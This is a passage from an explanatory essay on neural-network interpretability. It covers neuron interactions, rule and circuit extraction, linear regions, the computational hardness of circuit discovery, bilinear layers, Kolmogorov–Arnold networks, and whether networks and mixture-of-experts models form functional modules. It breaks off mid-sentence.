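Take a neuron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and with this weighted sum:

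z = 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 4

Switching x1 on raises z by 2, whether x2 is on or off. A researcher can therefore measure each input's effect separately and add up the results. For a weighted sum of 768 inputs, 768 effects and a starting value are a complete description. The ReLU changes this:

| x1 | x2 | z | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

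Switching x1 on now does nothing if x2 is off and adds 1 if x2 is on. Statisticians measure this dependence with an interaction effect:

interaction = f(both on) − f(only x1 on) − f(only x2 on) + f(both off)

For z, the interaction is 1 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 0. For the activation, it is 1.

Groups of three or more inputs can also have interactions that no smaller group within them has. A complete list of effects for 11 on/off inputs can have 2,048 entries, while a weighted sum needs only 12. All the entries for a neuron follow from its weights and bias, so the list is long because it describes a threshold inefficiently, not because the neuron contains that much information.

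### A majority vote

Suppose a neuron has 11 on/off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −5.5. For simplicity, it outputs 1 when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is on when at least six inputs are on.

When all 11 inputs are off, switching on any five has no effect, and when all are on, switching off any five has no effect either. A researcher who ablated the inputs one at a time while all were on would conclude that none of them mattered.

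We can also try to describe this neuron with if-then rules, such as "if inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are on, the neuron is on". Each of the 462 possible sets of six inputs needs its own rule, because no other rule applies when exactly those six are on. A decision diagram is more compact. We follow it by checking one input at a time, and the results so far determine which input we check next. For a majority vote, only the number of inputs found on and off matters, so many paths through the diagram can merge.

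| Inputs | Minimal if-then rules | Questions in the decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 462 | 36 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 121 |
| 101 | about 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,601 |

The words "at least 6 of 11" are a complete description, so the length of the shortest summary depends on what the summary may contain. A person may therefore be able to understand a neuron even if it provably needs an enormous number of if-then rules.

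Unequal weights make the one-line summary inaccurate. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and is on when its total is at least 8. "At least three of five" gives the right answer for 28 of the 32 possible input combinations. It fails, for example, when only the inputs with weights 5 and 4 are on, because their total of 9 is enough to turn the neuron on. We could describe the neuron exactly by listing how much each input counts and the total needed, but this merely repeats the weights. For a neuron with 768 different weights, the list would include all 768.

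A better approximation is "at least two of the inputs with weights 5, 4 and 3", which is right in 30 of the 32 cases. It ignores the two smallest weights and treats the other three as equal. This kind of approximation should work well if the weights fall into a few clusters, and badly if there are hundreds of weights that vary gradually in size.

Whether a neuron has a short summary also depends on which inputs occur. If the first six inputs of the 11-input majority neuron always switch on and off together in the training data, "the first input is on" predicts the neuron's output perfectly on that data. Real text produces only a tiny fraction of the possible input combinations, which may be one reason why neurons in language models can have short labels, such as "responds to numbers", despite having hundreds of inputs. But such a label can fail on unusual inputs.

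### Turning neurons into rules and diagrams

Researchers were already using "at least M of N" rules in the early 1990s. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built a network from rules written by experts, trained it to improve on them and then extracted the improved rules. Their method grouped similar weights, replaced each weight with its group's average and dropped groups that made no difference. It then wrote each neuron as a rule about how many of its conditions had to hold.

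The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network, and better than rules from a program that refined the experts' rules directly. Towell and Shavlik also called them "human comprehensible". In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, they had tested the method on real problems from molecular biology. But each neuron in these networks started out as a rule with a known meaning. A language model starts from random weights, so its neurons have no original rules to recover.

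A later approach describes a neuron exactly instead of simplifying it. In *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (2019), Choi, Shi and colleagues set out to translate networks into logical circuits. Their approach applies to neurons with on/off inputs and outputs, and builds a decision diagram for each one. The diagram goes through the inputs in order and keeps a running total of the weights of those that are on. Two paths merge when they have the same total at the same point, because the remaining inputs will affect both in the same way.

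Merging works best with small whole-number weights, which produce few different totals. For a neuron with 768 inputs and weights of −1, 0 or 1, the diagram needs at most 589,824 questions. With arbitrary weights, every combination of inputs might give a different total, and then few paths merge. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) notes that compiling a neuron is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast for every neuron. Its method for whole-number weights handled neurons with hundreds of inputs, compared with only dozens in the 2019 work.

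Researchers can apply the same method to other weights by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the decimals, as *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) explains. For example, multiplying 0.314 and −0.127 by 100 and truncating gives 31 and −12. A larger constant keeps more precision but allows more possible totals, so the diagram may grow.

A diagram with half a million questions is too large for a person to read, but a computer can use it to quickly work out facts about the neuron, such as how many of the possible inputs turn it on. Connecting the diagrams of several neurons gives an exact logical circuit for the network, but questions that are easy to answer from a single diagram can be hard to answer from the circuit. The method also doesn't apply directly to language models, whose neurons have continuous inputs and outputs.

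### One linear map for each on/off pattern

Networks of ReLU neurons with continuous inputs have a different kind of exact description. An active ReLU leaves its total unchanged, so once we know which neurons are on, the whole network is just a chain of weighted sums, which we can combine into one. In the XOR network, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, the pattern depends only on s = x1 + x2:

| Value of s | h1 | h2 | Output |
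|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | on | off | s |
| above 1 | on | on | 2 − s |

The network has three regions rather than four because h2 is never on when h1 is off. Inside each region, the effects of the two inputs add. The inputs interact only when a change in them crosses from one region to another.

If there were few regions, we could describe a network by listing the weighted sum for each. A network with N neurons has 2^N possible patterns, and in some networks the number of regions also grows exponentially with depth. One such network turns its input into a zigzag by repeatedly folding the line of possible inputs in half. It needs 3n + 4 neurons to make 2^n teeth, so 64 neurons can make more than a million.

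Trained networks appear to be much simpler. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took networks that recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions along straight lines through the space of possible images. Before training, a line crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose again, but stayed close to the number of neurons. By contrast, adding a little random noise to the zigzag network's weights and biases removes most of its teeth.

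Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a neuron adds a boundary only where its total crosses zero. To add many boundaries along a line, the total would have to cross zero many times. This takes very large weights or a precise arrangement of smaller ones. Random starting weights are unlikely to produce either, and both are hard for gradient descent to learn.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) extended the count to flat two-dimensional slices. Its formula predicts about N²/2 regions for a network with N neurons, regardless of depth. The paper also describes an attempt to produce more regions by training a 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that should reward a complicated function. The network started with about 4,608 regions, as predicted, and training increased this number by only a small factor.

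These results are less encouraging for listing all the regions. With d inputs, the typical number of regions grows roughly as N^d, as long as N is much larger than d. With more inputs than neurons, even an ordinary network can have every pattern. A single layer of 96 neurons with random weights and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit image, has 2⁹⁶ regions, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Most contain no real image, but even a list of one region for each of the 60,000 training images would be far too long to read.

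However, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many nearby regions in trained networks have nearly the same linear function. Crossing a boundary switches a single neuron, so the weighted sums on the two sides differ only by that neuron's contribution, a rank-one matrix. The training objective also affects the regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), networks trained in four ways on a simple two-dimensional dataset divided the plane differently, and the ordinary classifier had the most regions.

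The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to understand. A network might have an enormous number of regions because a hundred simple neurons switch independently, or because it computes something intricate. Also, only networks made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions have such regions. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of the ReLU, and its attention modules multiply activations together, so its behaviour isn't exactly linear anywhere.

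### Why the smallest circuit can be hard to find

Rather than describe every neuron, researchers often look for a circuit that accounts for one behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this search is for a computer. One problem it covers is finding a small set of neurons that, with all the others removed, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input.

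This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but if P ≠ NP, no method finds one quickly in every case. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks or when looking only for small circuits. No fast method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit is hard.

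The difficulty comes from the way neurons combine. For a single neuron with on/off inputs and output, we can easily find the fewest inputs that settle the result by taking inputs in order of their contribution to the current output until the rest could no longer change it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the same task is NP-hard for a network with just one hidden layer. Measuring redundancy is also hard, because checking whether a network would survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group may require trying a huge number of combinations, though this is manageable if the group is small.

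A computer can quickly do some useful searches, such as finding every neuron that is strongly active on one set of examples and weakly active on another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

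Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods for finding circuits work in much this way, removing one component at a time and leaving it out if the behaviour survives. This would explain why such methods often produce plausible circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail on new inputs. Drori's pruned circuits, which copied a sparse model's behaviour on the training examples but not on new ones, fit this description.

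These proofs concern the worst case. They use specially constructed networks in which finding a circuit amounts to solving a difficult puzzle, and gradient descent may never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far "speaks against this". Their proofs also require the circuit to match the network's output exactly, and they suggest studying whether allowing small differences would help. The search for a circuit on a single input can also be translated into a logical puzzle, and software for solving such puzzles often works well in practice.

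Researchers can find small circuits even in large models, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement, but nobody knows whether these are the smallest. The hardness results support the claim that a short description can take a lot of effort to find, but not the stronger claim that none exists, since even a very small circuit can be hard to find.

### Layers that only multiply pairs

One way to make interactions easier to study is to replace the nonlinear function with a simpler one. In a bilinear layer, each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

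g(x) = (w·x)(v·x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of terms, each containing a product of two inputs, such as 5·x1·x2, or the square of one. There are no interactions among three or more inputs. For 768 inputs, a table of 295,296 coefficients, one for each pair or square, describes the sum exactly. The table is large, but researchers have good tools for analysing such tables.

The best known is eigendecomposition. It rewrites the table, which mathematicians treat as a symmetric matrix, as a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a strength λ called its eigenvalue. The output becomes

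λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here each v is an eigenvector. The terms add without interacting, so a researcher can study each direction separately. Directions with small eigenvalues have little effect as long as the inputs stay within a normal range.

A single bilinear unit computes XOR if both of its lists of weights are (1, −1). The output is (x1 − x2)², which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The unit's table of interactions has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so in this case the decomposition finds the whole computation in a single direction, the difference between the inputs.

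Larger networks also use few directions. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and discarding all but a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The two strongest positive directions for the digit 5 detected its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Directions that counted against a 5 were harder to interpret.

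The most important directions were also similar across training runs, with an average similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means identical). So at least some networks have a repeatable structure in their weights.

Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to predict mistakes. In a network trained without protection against overfitting, the main directions gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank. They used this to design a pattern, confined to those pixels, that made the network misread digits, without having to run the network to find it. This is good evidence that the directions play a part in the computation and do not merely look like digits.

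For a test with a known answer, they trained a network to output "true" if an image resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one large positive direction, which measured similarity to that picture. Other researchers had worked out the rule from an ordinary network, but they had needed the training data and a hint about what to look for. The new method only works on bilinear networks, so it can't be used on that one.

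In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues traced how a bilinear layer handles negation. One output feature favours words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. It becomes active when two features of the input are present together, one for negative sentiment and one for words such as "not". Either feature alone has little effect, much as in an AND gate. A simplified version shows how two directions can do this:

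a × b = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

If only a is present, the two squares cancel. If both are present, the first square is 1 and the second is 0. The real layer had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, which matches this pattern.

Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but they also checked features more systematically in three language models with up to 16 layers. For most features, two directions were enough to predict how strongly the feature was active, with a correlation above 0.75 across the cases in which it was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variation, so a good deal of detail remains in the other directions.

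The method has two further limitations. First, a researcher has to choose an output direction before analysing the layer. In a deep model, these directions come from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on data. Second, eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, but features in superposition are not. If a layer combines many such features, one eigenvector may mix several of them.

Adding layers also brings back complicated interactions. A second bilinear layer multiplies the products from the first, so its output can depend on four inputs at once. After 12 layers, a single term can contain 4,096 factors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers in which attention also uses only multiplication and addition. Researchers can then treat an entire model as one large table of interactions and store it in compressed form. This lets them compare models exactly, but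 it doesn't make the table readable.

Bilinear layers reduce performance much less than weight-sparse training does. Pearce and colleagues found that a bilinear language model matched an ordinary one for the same training time and was slightly worse for the same amount of data. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind the best current designs. It proposes a different nonlinear function that closes this gap and keeps the readable structure in the weights. A survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), found only three substantial works that use such tables of interactions for interpretability.

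### Networks made of curves and sums

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are built without nonlinear functions of many inputs. Each connection has its own learned curve, which turns one number into another, and each unit only adds up the results. A researcher can plot any of these curves.

The idea comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n inputs, each within a limited range, has the form

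f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁)

Every Φ is a function of one number, and every s is a sum of curves, one for each input, so addition is the only operation that combines several numbers. In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues turned this into a practical design, the KAN, with more layers and smooth, adjustable curves. On small scientific problems, they could remove unneeded connections, recognise some of the remaining curves as familiar functions such as squares or sines, and write down a formula for the whole network. Barez and colleagues' survey lists KANs among the designs meant to be interpretable from the start.

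A KAN can be hard to understand even when each of its curves is easy to read. For example, it can multiply two numbers using the same identity as the negation example. The plots then show some straight lines and two parabolas, and the reader has to work out that together they compute a product. The interaction between the inputs is still there, in the way one layer's curves act on the sums from the previous layer.

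The theorem offers little help with this. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio pointed out in 1989 that the curves it requires can be extremely irregular, so neither a computer nor a person could make much use of them. Liu's networks use smooth curves instead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small network with smooth curves can represent the function.

KANs would also be hard to read in large networks. If a KAN replaced the connections from 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons in one block of GPT-2 Small, it would have about 2.4 million curves instead of weights. A curve takes several numbers to describe, so each connection would be harder to read than a single weight. Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. In a 2024 comparison by Runpeng Yu and colleagues, ordinary networks generally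 did better on images, text and sound, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. The evidence that KANs are readable therefore comes mainly from small problems whose answer is a short formula.

### How parts interact inside ordinary neurons

Both of these designs require training a new network. In ordinary networks, far fewer interactions might matter if the network is divided into parts other than individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues began to investigate this with the subcomponents that VPD found in their four-layer language model. Many subcomponents feed into the same neurons, and each neuron's response could in principle depend on all of them.

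They give a theoretical reason to expect something simpler. Suppose one block of neurons stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with the months of the year. If these two circuits interacted inside the neurons, each could disrupt the other's results, so training should keep them apart. Subcomponents of the same circuit could still interact strongly, and a few that are active almost all the time would interact with nearly everything. But a researcher could study several small groups and a few widely connected subcomponents much more easily than thousands that all interact.

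To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each subcomponent c interacts with every other subcomponent d. Their measure is the product of two numbers:

interaction of c with d = overlap in neurons × overlap in time

The first number is large if both subcomponents have strong connections to the same neurons. The second is large if both are needed, and strongly active, at the same points in a text. Each is measured relative to c's overlap with itself, so a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

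For example, suppose c connects to three neurons with strengths 1, 1 and 0, and d connects to them with strengths 0, 0.5 and 1. They share only the middle neuron, and the overlap is 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.25. If their overlap in time is also 0.25, the interaction is about 0.06. The interaction of d with c can differ from that of c with d, because a strong subcomponent may determine whether a neuron switches on while a weak one barely affects it.

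In the model's first layer, most interactions were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that a separate procedure had grouped together, and most of the others involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The theoretical argument predicts this pattern, which resembles Simon's table of heat flows, with blocks of strong interactions and weak ones elsewhere. The second layer had many more strong interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD did not decompose that layer properly, but the layer itself may be harder to separate into parts.

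Small values arise partly because VPD trains for decompositions in which each token needs few subcomponents, so most pairs are rarely needed together, whatever the neurons do. The measure also doesn't capture how much an interaction affects the model's output, and many weak interactions could add up. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation "very preliminary". A stronger test would be to predict each neuron's response from the few subcomponents that supposedly matter to it, then check whether the model still works when those predictions replace the real activations.

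## Do fully connected networks form modules without being told to?

Bushnaq and colleagues found groups of interacting parts only after a decomposition method had extracted them. It would be simpler if the neurons themselves fell into groups. Training could create such groups by making the weights between different groups very small.

A group of this kind would be a structural module, defined by its wiring. A functional module is a group that does one job, so removing it disrupts only that job. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that graph theorists use "modularity" in the structural sense, while engineers use it in the functional sense.

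### Wiring and function can disagree

A module of either kind can exist without the other. Suppose a network has to pass two unrelated numbers, p and q, to two outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, its neurons have no ReLU:

h1 = p

h2 = p

h3 = q

output 1 = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2

output 2 = h3 + 5·h1 − 5·h2

The neurons h1 and h2 form a functional module, because output 1 becomes zero when both are removed, while output 2 still equals q. But their strongest connections, with weights of 5 and −5, lead to output 2. Grouping neurons by the size of their weights would therefore wrongly assign h1 and h2 to output 2.

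Now take a different network for the same task:

h1 = p + q

h2 = p − q

output 1 = (h1 + h2) / 2

output 2 = (h1 − h2) / 2

We can add a second copy that handles two further numbers, r and s, and has no connections to the first. The wiring then forms two completely separate clusters, but each cluster handles two unrelated numbers, and removing h1 alone spoils both outputs of its copy.

### Cutting a network into clusters

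Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with a point for every neuron and a line for every weight. A line counts for as much as the weight's absolute value. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the neurons into 12 groups, trying to minimise this score:

n-cut = the sum, over all groups, of (weight leaving the group) / (total weight attached to the group's neurons)

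Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. This share is 0% if the groups are completely separate and about 92% for a random division into equal groups.

Any network with uneven weights can be cut better than that, even if the unevenness is accidental. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled version too. The table gives their results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits. Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons at each training step, and pruning gradually removed 90% of the weights.

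| Training | Weight leaving a group | The same, after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |

Networks trained on pictures of clothes showed the same pattern. The clustering is therefore not due to chance, but it is weak. Even in the most clusterable networks, about 70% of a group's connection weight leads outside the group, so they are far from nearly decomposable. The result also depends on how the network is trained. When Filan and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of every weight, no trained network was more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself.

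Researchers suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, which lets a network process each half separately. These networks were more clustered than copies with shuffled weights, and this held more consistently than it did for networks shown two digits of the same class. But networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise also clustered, about as strongly as those trained on real digits. Noise with random labels has no meaningful subtasks, so clustering alone is poor evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

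Six larger classifiers trained on ImageNet each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, although for ResNet-50 the difference was only about 1.4%. Small convolutional networks were mostly no more modular than their shuffles. All of these networks classify images, and Filan and colleagues left open whether the result holds for other tasks.

### Whether the clusters do anything in particular

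Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have a function. They removed a cluster's neurons from one layer and measured how much accuracy fell. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

An unusually large number of clusters were very important, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the typical cluster was less important than a random group with each of four clustering methods.

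Hod and colleagues also generated images that activated a whole cluster as strongly as possible. In most networks, one image could excite a cluster more strongly than it could excite a random group of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. But the clusters did not specialise in particular categories, such as one digit or one kind of animal. They recommend the method for finding groups worth studying further, since it can't identify what a group does.

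### One network that learns addition twice

A different approach starts with a subtask and looks for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network's weights and trained an on/off switch for each one on a single subtask, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork for that subtask, and flipping all the switches shows what the network can do without that subnetwork.

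In the first experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input that specified the operation. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in between, so the networks had partly specialised. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

The next task was to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The researchers presented one pair at a time, so the network could have used the same adding machinery for both. It did not, as its accuracy with different weights switched on shows:

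| Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

An accuracy of 1% is no better than guessing. The network had learned addition twice, in almost independent places. So whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they did the same thing.

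Csordás and colleagues think the reason is that ordinary networks have no simple way to move data around. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring each pair to the same neurons in the same form, then send the result to the right output. Ordinary weights have to both route and transform the numbers, and training rarely finds weights that do both.

In a further experiment, a network learned to read digits whose pixels had been scrambled differently for each new task. It used previously unused weights for each task until it had almost none left, even though a new first layer could have undone the scrambling and left the rest of the network unchanged.

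Specialisation without reuse makes a network harder to understand. A programmer needs to read a sorting routine only once, however many times a program calls it, but someone trying to understand this network would have to study both adders and discover that they do the same job.

### Subroutines inside a task

Adding two pairs of numbers is two separate tasks. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether networks also divide a single task into steps. In one of their puzzles, a network sees four images of two shapes each. In three, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick out the fourth. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with memorised templates.

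The researchers trained switches to find a subnetwork that checked only the "inside" rule, then deleted that subnetwork from the full model. If the checks are separate, the remaining model should still detect violations of the "touching" rule but miss violations of the "inside" rule. Many combinations of network and task showed this pattern to some degree, but the division was often incomplete. In one network, the check for touching occupied a small, removable subnetwork, while the check for the number of shapes was spread more widely.

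Training the switches may assemble a behaviour that the model does not have, as with Drori's nonsense task. Deleting the subnetwork is a better test than running it alone, because the training did not reward leaving the other check intact. Even so, when Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, some of their results were no different from chance.

They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammar puzzles. The subnetworks were more reliably separable when the model had been pretrained on general text, as all current language models are. Pretraining gave no such benefit for images.

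### Modules that are directions, not neurons

All these methods divide up neurons or weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can have functional modules even if none of its neurons is specialised. For example, suppose two neurons encode the numbers p and q as h1 = p + q and h2 = p − q. Both neurons respond to both numbers, but changing p moves the activations along the direction (1, 1), while changing q moves them along (1, −1). Removing the component along (1, 1) would erase p and leave q intact.

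Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science and examined two with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a signal, and reporting which of two signals is stronger. They looked for two parts such that removing either one harmed only its own task. Their score reflects damage to both the intended task and the other task, and is 0 when there is no clean separation.

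| What the parts can be | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Sets of perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Sets of directions at other angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smoothed ReLU, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh, removing neurons would reveal no modules, but removing directions would reveal a fairly clear separation. So the weak results for clusters of neurons do not rule out functional modules of another kind.

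For image and language models, the evidence is less direct. In one image model, Saha and colleagues found one set of directions for a picture's content and another for its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbours along the style directions shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours along the content directions. When each set had to be a group of neurons instead, the ratio was only 1.1. The result for directions shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but the researchers did not remove either set to test whether the model uses them separately. Someone must also name the two functions in advance, so the method can't list a network's modules.

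### An argument from counting

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some kind of decomposability. The essay *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* starts from the fact that many settings of the weights give the same function. A network with l layers computes f by applying simpler functions f₁ to fₗ one after another. Let N(f) be the number of weight settings that produce f. Then

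N(f) = the sum, over all ways of splitting f into f₁, …, fₗ, of N(f₁) × N(f₂) × … × N(fₗ)

A function that can be split in more ways tends to have more weight settings that implement it, so randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce it.

For example, suppose a layer takes a 0 or a 1 and can copy it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. Two such layers in sequence have 16 settings. Two of these copy the input overall (copy then copy, or flip then flip), two flip it, six always give 0 and six always give 1.

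The argument assumes that every setting is equally likely, which isn't true of gradient descent, although gradient descent may still reach functions with many settings more easily. The argument is also about splits into successive layers, which an architecture has anyway, rather than into separate groups of neurons within a layer. The functions favoured in the example ignore their input, so the bias may favour simplicity more than modularity. If a function can be split in many ways, a researcher may also find it harder to establish which split a particular network uses.

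### Pressures that produce modules

In Simon's parable of the watchmakers, interruptions favour building in modules. Biologists have proposed other pressures towards modularity and tested them by simulating evolution. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits whose goal alternated between "(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)" and "(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)". The circuits developed a separate module for each XOR and could adapt to a change of goal within a few generations. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal rarely became modular. Language models also learn many tasks with common subtasks, but these tasks are mixed together throughout training, so the result may not apply to them.

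Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that the networks in their simulations became modular even with a fixed goal if each connection carried a penalty. Filan and colleagues studied pruned networks because of this finding.

Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark brought the idea to gradient descent in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and adds a wiring cost to the loss:

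total loss = prediction loss + λ × the sum, over all connections, of (length × absolute weight)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on wiring. A connection of length 4 with a weight of 0.5 adds 2λ to the penalty. The program also swaps neurons when this shortens the wiring. If a swap reduces that connection's length to 1, its penalty falls to 0.5λ, and the network's function stays the same because of permutation symmetry. On small mathematical and machine-learning tasks, neurons that worked together ended up close together, and the modules were visible in a drawing of the network.

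*Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks, with the hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended it to networks that learn to make decisions from rewards, and added ways to extract the modules and work out what they do. Both papers used small networks, and penalising distance in a language model would be a much larger experiment.

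Filan and colleagues found a way to encourage structural modules that takes less computation. Before training, they randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then weakened the weights between groups and strengthened those within them. After ordinary training and pruning, 48% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% without this step. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.4% to 98.3%. The step had much less effect in convolutional networks.

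But better clusters do not necessarily have clearer functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that penalising a network for poor clustering lowered accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. It also describes a method in which groups of neurons compete during training. With sparse training, this method produced modules that could work alone. With dense training, it produced specialists that relied on one another, so studying them separately would mislead a researcher.

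### Experts in current language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. Many of the largest language models now have modules by design. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the mixture-of-experts design the dominant choice for scaling language models. It replaces each block of neurons with many smaller blocks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

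output = g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x) + … + g_N·E_N(x)

Here E₁(x) is the first expert's output and g₁ is the weight the router gives it. The router gives a weight of zero to every expert it does not choose. Experts in the same layer have no connections to one another, and the layer sums their weighted outputs. They are structural modules, but the design does not ensure that each performs a single function.

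Herbst and colleagues compared experts with ordinary blocks in 12 models by testing how well a single neuron could recognise each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. The best neurons inside experts did better than the best in ordinary models, especially in models that use a small fraction of their experts at a time. But the neurons in an expert had an easier test, since they only had to sort tokens that the router had already selected for that expert.

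A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most. A second language model used each label to pick out the passages where that expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts tended to have narrow tasks, such as completing chemical names or closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. The labels describe each expert's strongest contributions and may leave out much of its other work.

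In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a less encouraging conclusion. They recorded which experts three models used most on exam questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and biology. The overlap between fields was about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. In a model that uses eight experts per token, this means two fields typically share seven or eight of their top eight. The overlap may be inflated because they measured it at the last token of each question, where the format could matter more than the subject.

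These findings are compatible. Experts with narrow linguistic tasks will be active in every field because all text needs conjunctions, brackets and word endings. But this means nobody can remove "the biology experts" from such a model and leave the rest.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, measured how badly this fails and changed the training to fix it. Their model has 128 experts per layer, and each token uses eight. During training, the router first selects a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document can use only experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random. Because documents are usually about one subject, experts that work on the same subject learn to work together without subject labels.

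They then kept only the experts most relevant to a field and tested the model on questions from that field:

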